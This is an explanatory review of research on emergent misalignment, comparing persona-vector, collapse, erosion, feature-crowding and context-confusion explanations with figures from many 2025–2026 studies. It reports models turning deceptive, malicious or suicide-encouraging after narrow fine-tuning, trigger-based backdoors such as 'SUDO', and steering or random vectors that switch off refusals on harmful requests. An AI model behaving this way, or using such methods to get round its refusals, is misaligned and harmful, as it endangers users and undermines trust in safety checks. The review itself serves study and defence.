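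Removal sets the component along a direction to zero, while steering away subtracts a fixed amount from it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose the training data favors a value of 3 along the persona direction, and the intervention subtracts 4. The weights can then learn to produce 7, since 7 − 4 = 3. When the researchers stop subtracting after training, the value stays at 7, and the model is more misaligned than it would have been without the intervention. Under removal, the value is zero whatever the weights produce, so producing a larger value can't compensate.

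This reversal supports the claim that the persona direction matters, because random directions had no such effect. It also shows that suppressing a feature during training can strengthen it in the finished model.

Drake and Eberstadt also tried removal on the 32B model with insecure code. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, nearly as often as the random control (10.4%). So preventing the broad behavior doesn't always eliminate the narrow one. Insecure code may be easier to separate from a bad character than reckless advice is.

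In these experiments, however, they computed the persona direction from models that were already misaligned, so it does not meet the condition of being found before harmful training. They built a second vector from the original 32B chat model by prompting it to act as an evil or an ethical assistant. Adding this vector to the same model raised misalignment from zero to 11.5%, while adding a random vector had no effect. But removing the second vector from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment. Removing a direction computed from that fine-tuned model reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%.

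The failed removal is weak evidence against the vector found before harmful training. Researchers removed the vector at the last layer, where this could affect little of the computation, and removing it at every layer made the answers incoherent. Still, in the 32B model, this vector passed only the addition test, and the direction that passed the removal test came from the model after harmful training.

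The persona may also be less unified than the overlap between Nadaf's four fields suggests. Drake and Eberstadt computed a direction for each of four kinds of harmful data, correcting for activations varying much more along some directions than others. The directions for code and medicine had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs had 0.12 or less. Retraining on the code data with different random seeds gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise alone doesn't explain the differences between kinds of data. Each kind seems to use its own mixture of directions, with a small part in common.

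### Reuse as a shortcut

Whether a model reuses an old persona may depend on how freely the training method can change its weights. Many developers fine-tune with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The *rank* of the correction limits how many independent directions it can use. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and has no such limit.

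Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32B chat model on the same insecure code using LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA produced 3.4% broad misalignment over four runs and full fine-tuning produced 0.3%, although the fully fine-tuned model did learn to write insecure code. With LoRA, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The LoRA updates were also more concentrated along the persona direction, at 3.7 times the chance level, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

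Like Wang and colleagues, they explain that training reuses an existing persona because it is a shortcut to a lower loss, but they add that the shortcut matters for insecure code only when the model can change little else. With more freedom, training builds a dedicated mechanism for the code, and the persona is no longer useful. If they are right, the model that built a new mechanism was safer than the one that reused the persona, which became broadly misaligned. A comparison that treats new features as the main sign of danger would then rank the two models in the wrong order.

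The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Drake and Eberstadt infer the dedicated mechanism from behavior and weight changes and have not isolated it. Higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data more closely, so the adapters differed in more than rank. The pattern did not appear in the 7B and 14B models. Full fine-tuning also does not protect against openly harmful data. After training on bad medical advice, the fully fine-tuned 32B model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time, close to the 25% with LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt think such data is already so close to broad misalignment that fitting it makes the model broadly misaligned under either method.

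### How early persona directions form

Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already had chat training, so either pretraining or chat training could have created it. Drake and Eberstadt found that their 32B model had at least the information needed to tell misaligned answers from aligned ones before chat training. Using only the base model's activations, they ranked a random misaligned answer above a random aligned one about 89% of the time.

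Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked directly for the origin of persona vectors. They used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. At each of 17 points, they had the model continue texts about a character called Alex, described in the prompt as having either a trait (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness or humor) or its opposite. They used a judge model to discard texts that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The persona vector for each trait was the difference between the model's average activations for the two kinds of text.

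Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed even earlier, since the method can't work until the model writes coherent text. Steering toward evil reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while steering toward humor still barely worked at the end. Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished chat model, so chat training didn't have to create these directions and didn't erase them.

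However, an early vector can differ substantially from the one at the end of pretraining. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3, so about 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the final one. The researchers also extracted vectors for evil from descriptions, dialogues and stories. These had similarities below 0.5 with each other, yet all of them steered the model toward evil. Different directions can evidently produce the same trait, so a direction that works for steering may not be the one that later training uses.

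Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B, where the earliest available copy had completed 1.4% of pretraining. Vectors from that copy already worked on the model itself. For most traits, early vectors also steered the finished chat model, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, in a run of about 15 trillion, had almost no effect on it. The early origin is therefore least consistent between the two models for evil, the trait most relevant to emergent misalignment. They did no harmful fine-tuning, so they have not tested whether it uses the directions they traced.

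## Other explanations of emergent misalignment

According to the persona explanation, harmful fine-tuning makes an existing bad character more active in the assistant's answers. Other researchers think training creates the character, damages the model's ability to play characters at all, or undoes the model's earlier alignment. Two other explanations don't involve a character. In one, training strengthens harmful features because they lie close to the features it targets. In the other, training changes how the model represents questions.

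### A character learned in training

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* is closest to the persona explanation, but describes character as a hidden variable that the model acquires during fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One version of the data had incorrect answers, and in another GPT-5 wrote the answers as an openly evil assistant. The evil answers produced much more broad misalignment than the incorrect ones, which produced almost none. Training on the evil answers also barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so corrupted knowledge can't explain the misalignment.

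This result is less surprising than the one in GPT-4o, because openly malicious answers demonstrate the malice that the tests measure. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also doesn't hold generally, since the same Llama model became broadly misaligned when Vetter and colleagues trained it on subtly harmful advice.

In a second experiment, the models learned to be evil only when a trigger such as "SUDO" preceded the question. The trigger shifted their activations along a persona vector for evil, and larger shifts were associated with more evil answers. The paper calls this evidence correlational. We would expect the same pattern whether fine-tuning had built a new character or connected an old one to a new trigger (rerouting), so the experiments don't show that the character is new.

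### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning damages what they call the "persona model", the internal machinery a language model uses to represent characters and keep them distinct.

The experiment used three versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B: the original, one trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. Every version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. Each character answered 30 questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

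The answers moved toward the ends of the scale. In GPT-4o, the share of 0s and 5s was 19% originally, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Training on secure code therefore raised the share by 29 percentage points, just over half the 54-point increase from insecure code.

Repeated answers also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente defined consistency as one divided by the spread of the answers, measured as the standard deviation of a character's ten answers to a question, averaged over all characters and questions. Across the four families, consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. A 75% fall means the spread quadrupled, and a 60% fall means it grew to 2.5 times its original size. Benign training therefore accounts for four fifths of the lost consistency but only about half of the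 added spread.

The harmful training did more than add to the same effect. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, the ten answers differed by at least four points for 109 of 3,000 pairs of character and question, compared with 2 after training on secure code and none before either. A general loss of ability probably didn't cause this, because none of the four model families got detectably worse on MMLU, and all three versions of GPT-4o made no mistakes on 300 simple table lookups in the same answer format.

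However, the characters' average answers moved further apart, by 70% on the researchers' measure, whereas "collapse" suggests that the characters became more alike. The questionnaires support the idea that the characters became cruder and less stable more than the idea that the model stopped telling them apart.

Costa and Vicente looked for a loss of distinctions in the activations of Qwen3-235B. They gave the model 1,000 character descriptions and recorded the activation at the last token of each. Then they computed the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions carry most of the variation among the characters:

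PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one of the perpendicular principal directions. If four directions have a variance of 1 each, PR is 4²/4 = 4. If one direction has all the variance, PR is 1. Moving every character the same distance toward a villain leaves PR unchanged, so that shift alone can't explain a fall in PR.

In most layers, PR fell slightly and unevenly. The clearest difference was at the final layer, where PR was 10.5% below the original after training on insecure code and about 3.5% below after training on secure code.

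But PR can fall even when no distinction is lost. Suppose fine-tuning raises the first of the four variances from 1 to 4 and leaves the others unchanged. PR becomes 7²/(16 + 3), or about 2.6, even though the characters vary as much as before along the other three directions. Strengthening one old direction more in some characters than in others would raise its variance in this way, so the measurement is compatible with reweighting.

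Qwen3-235B is also an awkward model for this test because both kinds of training damaged it badly. Its coherence score on open questions fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after training on insecure code and to 45.6 after training on secure code. GPT-4o remained coherent, so its questionnaire results are more convincing, but the activation analysis did not include it.

Costa and Vicente say that collapse can accompany a shift toward a bad character, but a shift alone doesn't easily explain one of their results. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, mostly rated every moral concern high. Other toxic characters might answer differently, so this result excludes only the ones Costa and Vicente tested.

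Collapse differs from recombination because the model loses structure instead of using it in a new way. It would also need no new features, so a search for them would miss the damage.

### Erosion of earlier alignment

Giordani (2025) also attributes emergent misalignment to damage, arguing in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on insecure code makes a chat model revert toward its base model. Giordani ran insecure code through the base, chat and misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and took the average difference between chat and base activations as an "alignment direction". Along this direction, the misaligned model's activations stayed close to the chat model's in early layers but moved toward the base model's in deeper ones.

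A model's position along one direction can't show that it has returned to its state before chat training, because it can lose what chat training added along that direction and still change in new ways along others. Erosion of alignment also can't fully explain the broad misalignment of the helpful-only GPT-4o or of the base model trained on insecure code, because those models had little or no alignment to lose. Erosion may be enough in other cases. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) found emergent misalignment in models that had been made to unlearn refusal in a narrow area.

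In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both training runs. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to lose more alignment (correlation −0.60). They consider this consistent with erosion, but acknowledge that it may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

Their results on timing are a problem for the persona explanation. At the last saved copy before misalignment appeared, the models had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. If adopting a bad persona is a shortcut to a lower loss, it should help early in training, not after the model has nearly finished learning. However, the persona could strengthen early but affect answers only later. The GPT-4o experiments offer some support for this, because the toxic persona latent became more active at doses of bad data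 too low to cause misalignment. Measuring such a latent throughout training would help test whether the persona strengthens before misalignment appears.

Another explanation is erosion, in which fine-tuning weakens what chat training added and the base model's tendencies reappear. This only changes the strength of existing features, as removing refusal does.

### Feature crowding

In *superposition*, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which forces some feature directions close together. According to a summary by Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) use this crowding to explain emergent misalignment. Using SAEs, they found that fine-tuning data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its features lie close to toxic ones.

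That closeness is the measured part. The claim that neighboring features strengthen together follows from the geometry. Let a and b be feature directions of length one with a cosine similarity of c, and suppose training adds ta to an activation h. The strength of b changes from b · h to

b · (h + ta) = b · h + tc.

If c = 0.3 and t = 10, b becomes stronger by 3, even if no training example involved b. If a stands for careless advice and b for cruelty, training on careless advice also makes the model somewhat crueler.

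This doesn't guarantee a change in behavior. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual view that superposition causes interference, which a network filters out with nonlinear functions that set weak signals to zero. If later layers filter out b below a strength of 4, an increase from 0 to 3 has no effect. To change behavior, crowding therefore has to strengthen b enough to pass such filters.

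The more serious difficulty is explaining why the features are close. Prieto and colleagues point out that most research on superposition assumes features occur independently, which is unrealistic for text. Careless advice and cruelty may have close features because the same kinds of people produce both. If so, the crowding explanation is partly the persona explanation in geometric terms. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could find a feature that is close to the training data's features but unrelated in meaning, and test whether fine-tuning strengthens it as much as an equally close toxic feature.

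Some evidence suggests that different data strengthens different directions. In Olmo 3.1 32B, Li and colleagues found that the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%. These results fit crowding better than a single evil persona, but they would also fit several personas.

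If the crowding explanation is right, emergent misalignment requires only features the model already has, and no persona. Training would reweight a harmful feature as a side effect of reweighting a neighboring one.

### Questions that look alike to the model

Li and colleagues also tried to predict which questions would receive harmful answers. Before harmful training, they measured the distance between each question's activation and the average activation of the training questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with how harmful the answers were after training, so questions closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers. The original models' answers showed almost no such relationship.

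These correlations are for the best layer in each model and for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions and explained 22% to 52% of the variance.

When Li and colleagues instead prompted the original models to be evil, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. This is a good argument against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but fine-tuning could also activate a persona more strongly on questions that resemble the training data. We can therefore use distance to predict where the harm appears, but not to identify which features produce it.

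Training could affect similar questions in similar ways. If a layer computes hW from an activation h and training changes the weights by ΔW, the output for the same h changes by hΔW, so questions with similar activations receive similar changes. Zhang and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5 models. Training and test questions shifted in more similar directions when their original activations overlapped more.

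Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, showed that training can make a model misaligned even when every training example is good. They trained models to recommend keeping research data so that others can reproduce the results, then asked what a mobile app should do with its users' data. In four Llama and Qwen models, the share of misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Training on sex-based selection in animal breeding raised the share of misaligned answers about gender equality from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

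To test the cause, researchers computed the average shift that fine-tuning had produced in the model's activations on the training questions. They then added this shift to the original model's activations on the test questions, at every layer, without changing its weights. The original model gave significantly more misaligned answers with this shift than with a random vector, so it could produce the harmful answers once it represented the questions differently. But adding the shift at every layer also supplies much of what the changed weights would have computed, so the test doesn't prove that the original model had every part of the mechanism.

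Bakman and colleagues also changed the training so that the models' activations on the training questions were less like their activations on the test questions. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings. But the models also fitted the training data less well, with an average loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, so weaker learning may explain part of the improvement.

Context confusion doesn't seem to involve a general bad character. The misalignment directions for the three subjects studied were nearly at right angles to each other, and the models gave at most 2% misaligned answers on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. Context confusion therefore can't by itself explain why GPT-4o praised Nazi ideology after training on code. But it is harder to detect, because both the training data and the model can pass general safety checks. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did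 not reliably reduce the privacy problem, but adding 50 good examples about privacy brought it back to roughly its original level.

The rerouting of old features is a plausible but unproven explanation. It is the natural interpretation because advice to keep data was already available to the model and became active in the wrong context. But the researchers computed their vectors from fine-tuned models and did not test whether the original model already used those directions.

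### Removing old weights before training

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested whether emergent misalignment depends on parts that already exist, without assuming a persona. They first collected a fine-tuned model's answers to questions from the harmful dataset. For each weight W in the model before harmful training, they estimated how setting it to zero would change the loss L on those answers:

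change in L ≈ −W × (∂L/∂W).

A large positive value means the weight helps produce the answers. The researchers set a few of these weights to zero, sparing those that matter for ordinary tasks, and then did the harmful fine-tuning. The models still learned the narrow behavior but became less misaligned on other subjects. In most cases, zeroing weights chosen with one dataset also reduced the misalignment caused by another.

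This is good evidence that the broad misalignment depends partly on mechanisms that existed before the harmful training. It doesn't show whether those mechanisms are a persona, a crowded group of features or something else. The weights alone are also not enough to produce the misalignment, because language models stop working when only such a small set of weights remains.

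## Steering a model without changing its weights

Fine-tuning can change billions of weights, so even when an old feature drives the new behavior, training may also have built something new. Steering the trusted model is a sharper test because it leaves every weight unchanged. If the steered model explains how to run a Ponzi scheme, its knowledge of fraud must come from the original weights, since a single vector that is the same for every question could hardly contain the answers.

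However, the researchers supply the vector, and it may add something the model did not already have. How much it adds depends on whether they compute it from the trusted model, optimize it on an example, or take it from a fine-tuned copy.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. The method starts from a description of the trait in words. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows it in these steps:

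1. Write five instructions that encourage the trait, five that encourage its opposite, and 20 questions likely to bring it out.
2. Have the model answer the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and discard answers that score below 50 on either.
4. At each layer, compute the vector v as the difference between the average activations for the two sets of remaining answers.

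The vector v comes entirely from the target model's own activations. Another model usually writes the instructions, but which model writes them seems to matter little. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors based on instructions from several models all worked on Llama 3 8B. A greater weakness is that the two sets of answers differ in wording, so v can capture vocabulary and tone along with the trait. Nadaf avoided this by having the model read identical text twice.

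Adding v makes the model show the trait without being instructed to. How strongly the model responds depends on its training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors for evil and sycophancy lost much of their effect on OLMo 3 when its developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The earlier training stage, in which the model imitated good answers, had not weakened the vectors' effect.

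Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to study fine-tuning. They measured how far training moved the model's activations along each vector, and this predicted how much the corresponding trait changed. To limit such changes, they used *preventative steering*, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training and stops afterwards. This works by the same arithmetic that made subtraction backfire for Drake and Eberstadt. If the training data favors a value of 3 along the vector and the researchers supply 3, training doesn't push the weights to produce any of it. When the researchers stop adding the vector, the value returns to about zero.

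*Where is the Mind?* (2026) uses the link between steering and fine-tuning to argue that fine-tuning reuses mechanisms the model already has. Fine-tuning can have the effect of adding a constant vector b to the residual stream. If b = αv, where v is the steering vector and α its strength, the fine-tuned and steered models behave identically, so the paths from v to the behavior must already exist in the original weights. The argument is sound for the constant part of an update, but weight changes usually also have effects that vary with the input, which steering with a fixed vector can't reproduce.

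### The direction of the default assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including consultants, pirates and ghosts. For each model, they took the average activation when it answered as itself and subtracted the average over the characters it had fully adopted. The resulting direction, the *assistant axis*, measures how far the model is acting as its default assistant.

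Moving the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen played an economist without steering, it still described itself as developed by Alibaba. With steering, it described itself as born in São Paulo. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma changed to a mystical, theatrical style.

Moving a model away from its assistant character allows it to take on other characters, some of them dangerous, but does not in itself make the model harmful. Steering in that direction made persona jailbreaks only slightly more successful, though they already worked 65% to 89% of the time. In another test, the researchers gave the models a character in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The farther the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But the demon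 character gave harmful answers more often than the angel, even though both are about equally far from the assistant. These results agree with OpenAI's finding in GPT-4o that weakening assistant features causes only limited misalignment.

Ordinary conversation can move a model along the same axis. The models drifted away from the assistant end when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. To prevent such drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the component of the activation along the axis. If v̂ is the axis scaled to length one, the rule is

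h′ = h − min(v̂ · h − τ, 0) v̂.

If τ is 5, the rule adds 2v̂ to raise a component of 3 to 5, but leaves a component of 7 unchanged. Applying the rule at several layers reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

Part of the axis seems to exist before chat training. When the researchers added the chat models' axis to the base versions of Gemma and Llama, the base models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

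### A vector optimized on one example

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) needed only one training example. They kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent to search for a vector that makes a chosen output more probable. In its simplest form, the search minimizes

loss(v) = −ln P(y | x, v),

where x is the prompt, y is the chosen output and v is the vector added to the activations. As Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, summarize the result, vectors that steered a model toward vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

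One piece of insecure code contains far fewer traces of a bad character than the 6,000 examples in the original experiment. It also contains nothing about the subjects of the other questions, so the model must have supplied that content itself. This supports Wang and colleagues' idea that broad misalignment is easy to specify.

But the experiment doesn't show that the vector is a feature the model already had. The search has thousands of adjustable numbers and only one output to fit, so many different vectors could succeed. The loss above doesn't favor directions the model normally uses.

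### Vectors from fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues took their vectors from models that had already learned narrow harmful tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 6,000 programming requests. At each layer, the vector is

v = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation),

taken first over the tokens of each request and then over the requests. They added 3v at four middle layers of the original model while it read a new prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer. They added nothing while it wrote the rest, although its attention could still use the steered tokens.

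The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety tests, including malware, fraud and physical harm. Vectors from models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice also produced harmful answers. The table gives the share of coherent harmful answers for vectors from models trained on insecure code, on one of the tests, which has 313 requests.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
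|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

When the researchers steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B instead, harm rose and then fell as the steering got stronger. The rate was 0.3% at strength 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. At strength 5, only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent. The rate fell to zero because the text had degenerated into fragments such as stray formatting markers, not because the model had become safe again.

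The steering effect that Cao and colleagues call emergent misalignment is closer to a jailbreak. Both tests consist of harmful requests, so they measure whether steering stops the model from refusing. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code typically still refused harmful requests but misbehaved on innocent ones.

Steering also amplifies the change from fine-tuning. Each layer passes its activations to the next, so the four pushes add up. If v is similar at all four layers, the total is about 12 times the average change from fine-tuning. This may be why steered Llama gave harmful answers so much more often than the fine-tuned version.

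As a control, the researchers made a vector from Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on secure code. Steering with it produced no harmful answers, and nearly all the answers were coherent, so the content of the training data matters. However, they did not scale this vector to the length of the insecure-code vector, so weaker steering might explain part of the difference. The model fine-tuned on secure code itself gave harmful answers to 9.9% of requests in one test and 15.0% in the other. The vector, an average difference in activations, evidently did not capture whatever had weakened that model's refusals.

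### An old honesty vector in a misaligned model

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse experiment, which used a vector from a well-behaved model to correct a misaligned one. Llama 3.3 70B responded to 50 scenarios in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and the affected user asked about it. It answered each scenario twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deflect. A linear classifier trained on the activations from both sets of answers gave the honesty direction v̂ and a boundary m between honest and dishonest activations.

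The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. To correct it, they changed only tokens whose component along v̂ was below m. Moving the component to a fixed target on the honest side lowered the rate to 24.2%. Moving it across the boundary by an amount proportional to its distance from m lowered the rate to 20.8%.

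General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop in misalignment. The proportional method reduced misalignment more than the fixed-target method did, even though it did less damage. It lowered the original model's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 82.2% to 78.9%, while the fixed-target method lowered it to 65.8%.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that the harmful training did not rotate the honesty direction, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that later layers of the misaligned model still respond to the old direction. A direction can rotate a long way and remain usable, as the early persona vectors in OLMo 3 did. Extracting the honesty vector again from the misaligned model and comparing it with the original would test for rotation directly.

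Steering also did not return the model to its earlier state. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the model's honesty score was 56.3% originally, 46.2% after the harmful training, and 79.4% or 74.6% with steering. The steered model was more honest on this test than the original but still gave misaligned answers far more often, so some of the misalignment must involve something other than a loss of honesty.

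### What random vectors do

If almost any steering vector would have produced a harmful answer, that answer is weak evidence about the particular vector used. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Rogue Scalpel* with random vectors, each scaled relative to the average length of the activations at the layer where they added it. Without steering, the models refused all 100 harmful requests in the test set. Random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors with 75% of the average activation length produced 4.6% compliance, while accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%.

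The random vectors may work partly because Llama rescales activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. If the original activation has length 1 and the added vector has length 0.75 at right angles to it, the sum has length √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25. After rescaling, every original feature has only 1/1.25, or 80%, of its former strength. A refusal signal that was only just strong enough might then fail. The random vectors probably do not work by pointing against the refusal direction, because activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

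Vectors with harmless meanings carry the same risk. In the same model, 817 of 1,000 SAE features caused compliance with at least one harmful request. One of the most effective, a feature for modal verbs, worked on 35 of the 100 requests. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no similarity between the harmful SAE features and the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering Qwen 14B toward "self-awareness" raised harmful compliance from 4% to 42%.

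A steering vector for one trait can also contain a separate part that weakens refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) estimated this part for three traits and removed the average from the vector for a fourth, sycophancy. That vector's effect on harmful compliance fell from 10.6 to 4.7 percentage points, and the vector still made the model sycophantic.

These results matter most for experiments that use harmful requests, such as those of Cao and colleagues. The rates in those experiments are higher than most of the random-vector rates, but the models and steering strengths differ. A better comparison would be a random vector of the same length in the same model. Innocent questions are a stricter test because the model has to introduce the harm itself. In experiments by Nadaf and by Drake and Eberstadt, persona vectors caused misalignment on such questions,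 while random vectors did not.

### Activations that no prompt produces

The main objection to treating steering as evidence of reuse is that the vector comes from outside the model's normal computation. It might add information the model lacked or push the activations into a region they never reach on their own, and in either case the experiment would have created some of the danger.

A vector of 5,120 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up about 10 kilobytes, as much as a few pages of text, so it could carry a non-negligible amount of information. How much of that could be new to the model depends on where the vector comes from.

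| Source of the vector | What it could bring from outside | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| The original model's own activations | The researchers' choice of contrast | Misaligned answers to innocent questions |
| Optimization on one example | Anything that makes the chosen output more probable | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
| A fine-tuned copy minus the original | Anything the fine-tuning created | Harmful answers to harmful requests |

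A steering vector from the original model is the best evidence for recombination, because it is a difference between states that the model itself produced. A vector from a fine-tuned copy might be new. But the original model's later layers, which have had no harmful training, still turn it into fluent harmful text, so even a new vector would be activating mechanisms the model already had.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) make the concern about unnatural activations precise in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They prove that, under realistic assumptions about how a model gets its weights, there is zero probability that a steered activation exactly equals one produced by any prompt. The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights. This function is smooth in a strong sense, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set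 of weights with probability zero. Finding one set of weights where the distance isn't zero rules out the first possibility. Even if a vector is designed to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

But exact equality is a very strict standard. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so there are only finitely many of a given length, and the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. An activation moved by a billionth of its length would almost surely miss all of these points too, yet the model's behavior would not noticeably change. The experiments by Mishra and colleagues are more informative. They searched for prompts that would reproduce the steered activations in three models, and even the candidates they found produced activations far from the steered ones.

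They conclude that steering a model into a behavior doesn't prove that a user could get the same behavior with a prompt. As an example, they cite a trial in which Anthropic steered Claude 4.5 to suppress its recognition of tests and observed misaligned behavior 8% of the time. But a weight update isn't limited to what prompts can do, because fine-tuning can add a constant vector to the activations, just as steering does.

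Later layers may also bring unusual activations back to normal. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate basins and that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back into one. On this account, steering works when it pushes the activation into a different basin. The model would then end up close to a state it can reach naturally, even if the activation was unnatural just after the push.

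The drift that Lu and colleagues observed is more direct evidence, because conversation moved the activations away from the assistant end without an added vector. In other steering studies, researchers could check whether their vectors stay within a natural range by measuring how far the activations extend along the vector when the unsteered model plays a villain. They could then test whether a push of that size is enough to produce harmful answers to innocent questions.

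## Misaligned behavior induced by examples in the prompt

When researchers put examples in a prompt, they supply only text, so the model computes every activation itself. Any misaligned answers therefore come from the trusted model exactly as its developer released it. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but it may push the activations into states that no prompt would produce.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 conference presentation of the insecure code experiment, Betley, Tan and colleagues report an early, failed attempt to reproduce the effect through in-context learning, using examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

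Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues did find the effect in models from the Gemini, Grok, Kimi K2 and Qwen families (*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, 2026). After reading 16 examples of narrow bad behavior, the models gave misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions between 1% and 24% of the time, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Two examples were sometimes enough. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent misaligned answers.

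Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between staying safe and following the context. Misalignment fell when they instructed models to prioritize safety and rose when they instructed them to prioritize the context. Other explanations predict this too, since a reminder about safety might also weaken a bad persona that the examples had activated. But if following the context is part of the cause, an update that made a model follow its context more closely could make it more dangerous under such prompts without changing any feature related to harm.

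### The same advice as demonstrations or documents

A prompt full of harmful answers exposes the model to harmful text and also gives it a pattern to continue. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors. They drew ten sets of eight answers from risky financial advice and another ten from reckless advice about extreme sports. One version of the prompt presented a set as demonstrations, pairing each answer with a user's question, and ended with a new question for the assistant. The other version presented the same answers word for word as excerpts from reference documents, without the original questions.

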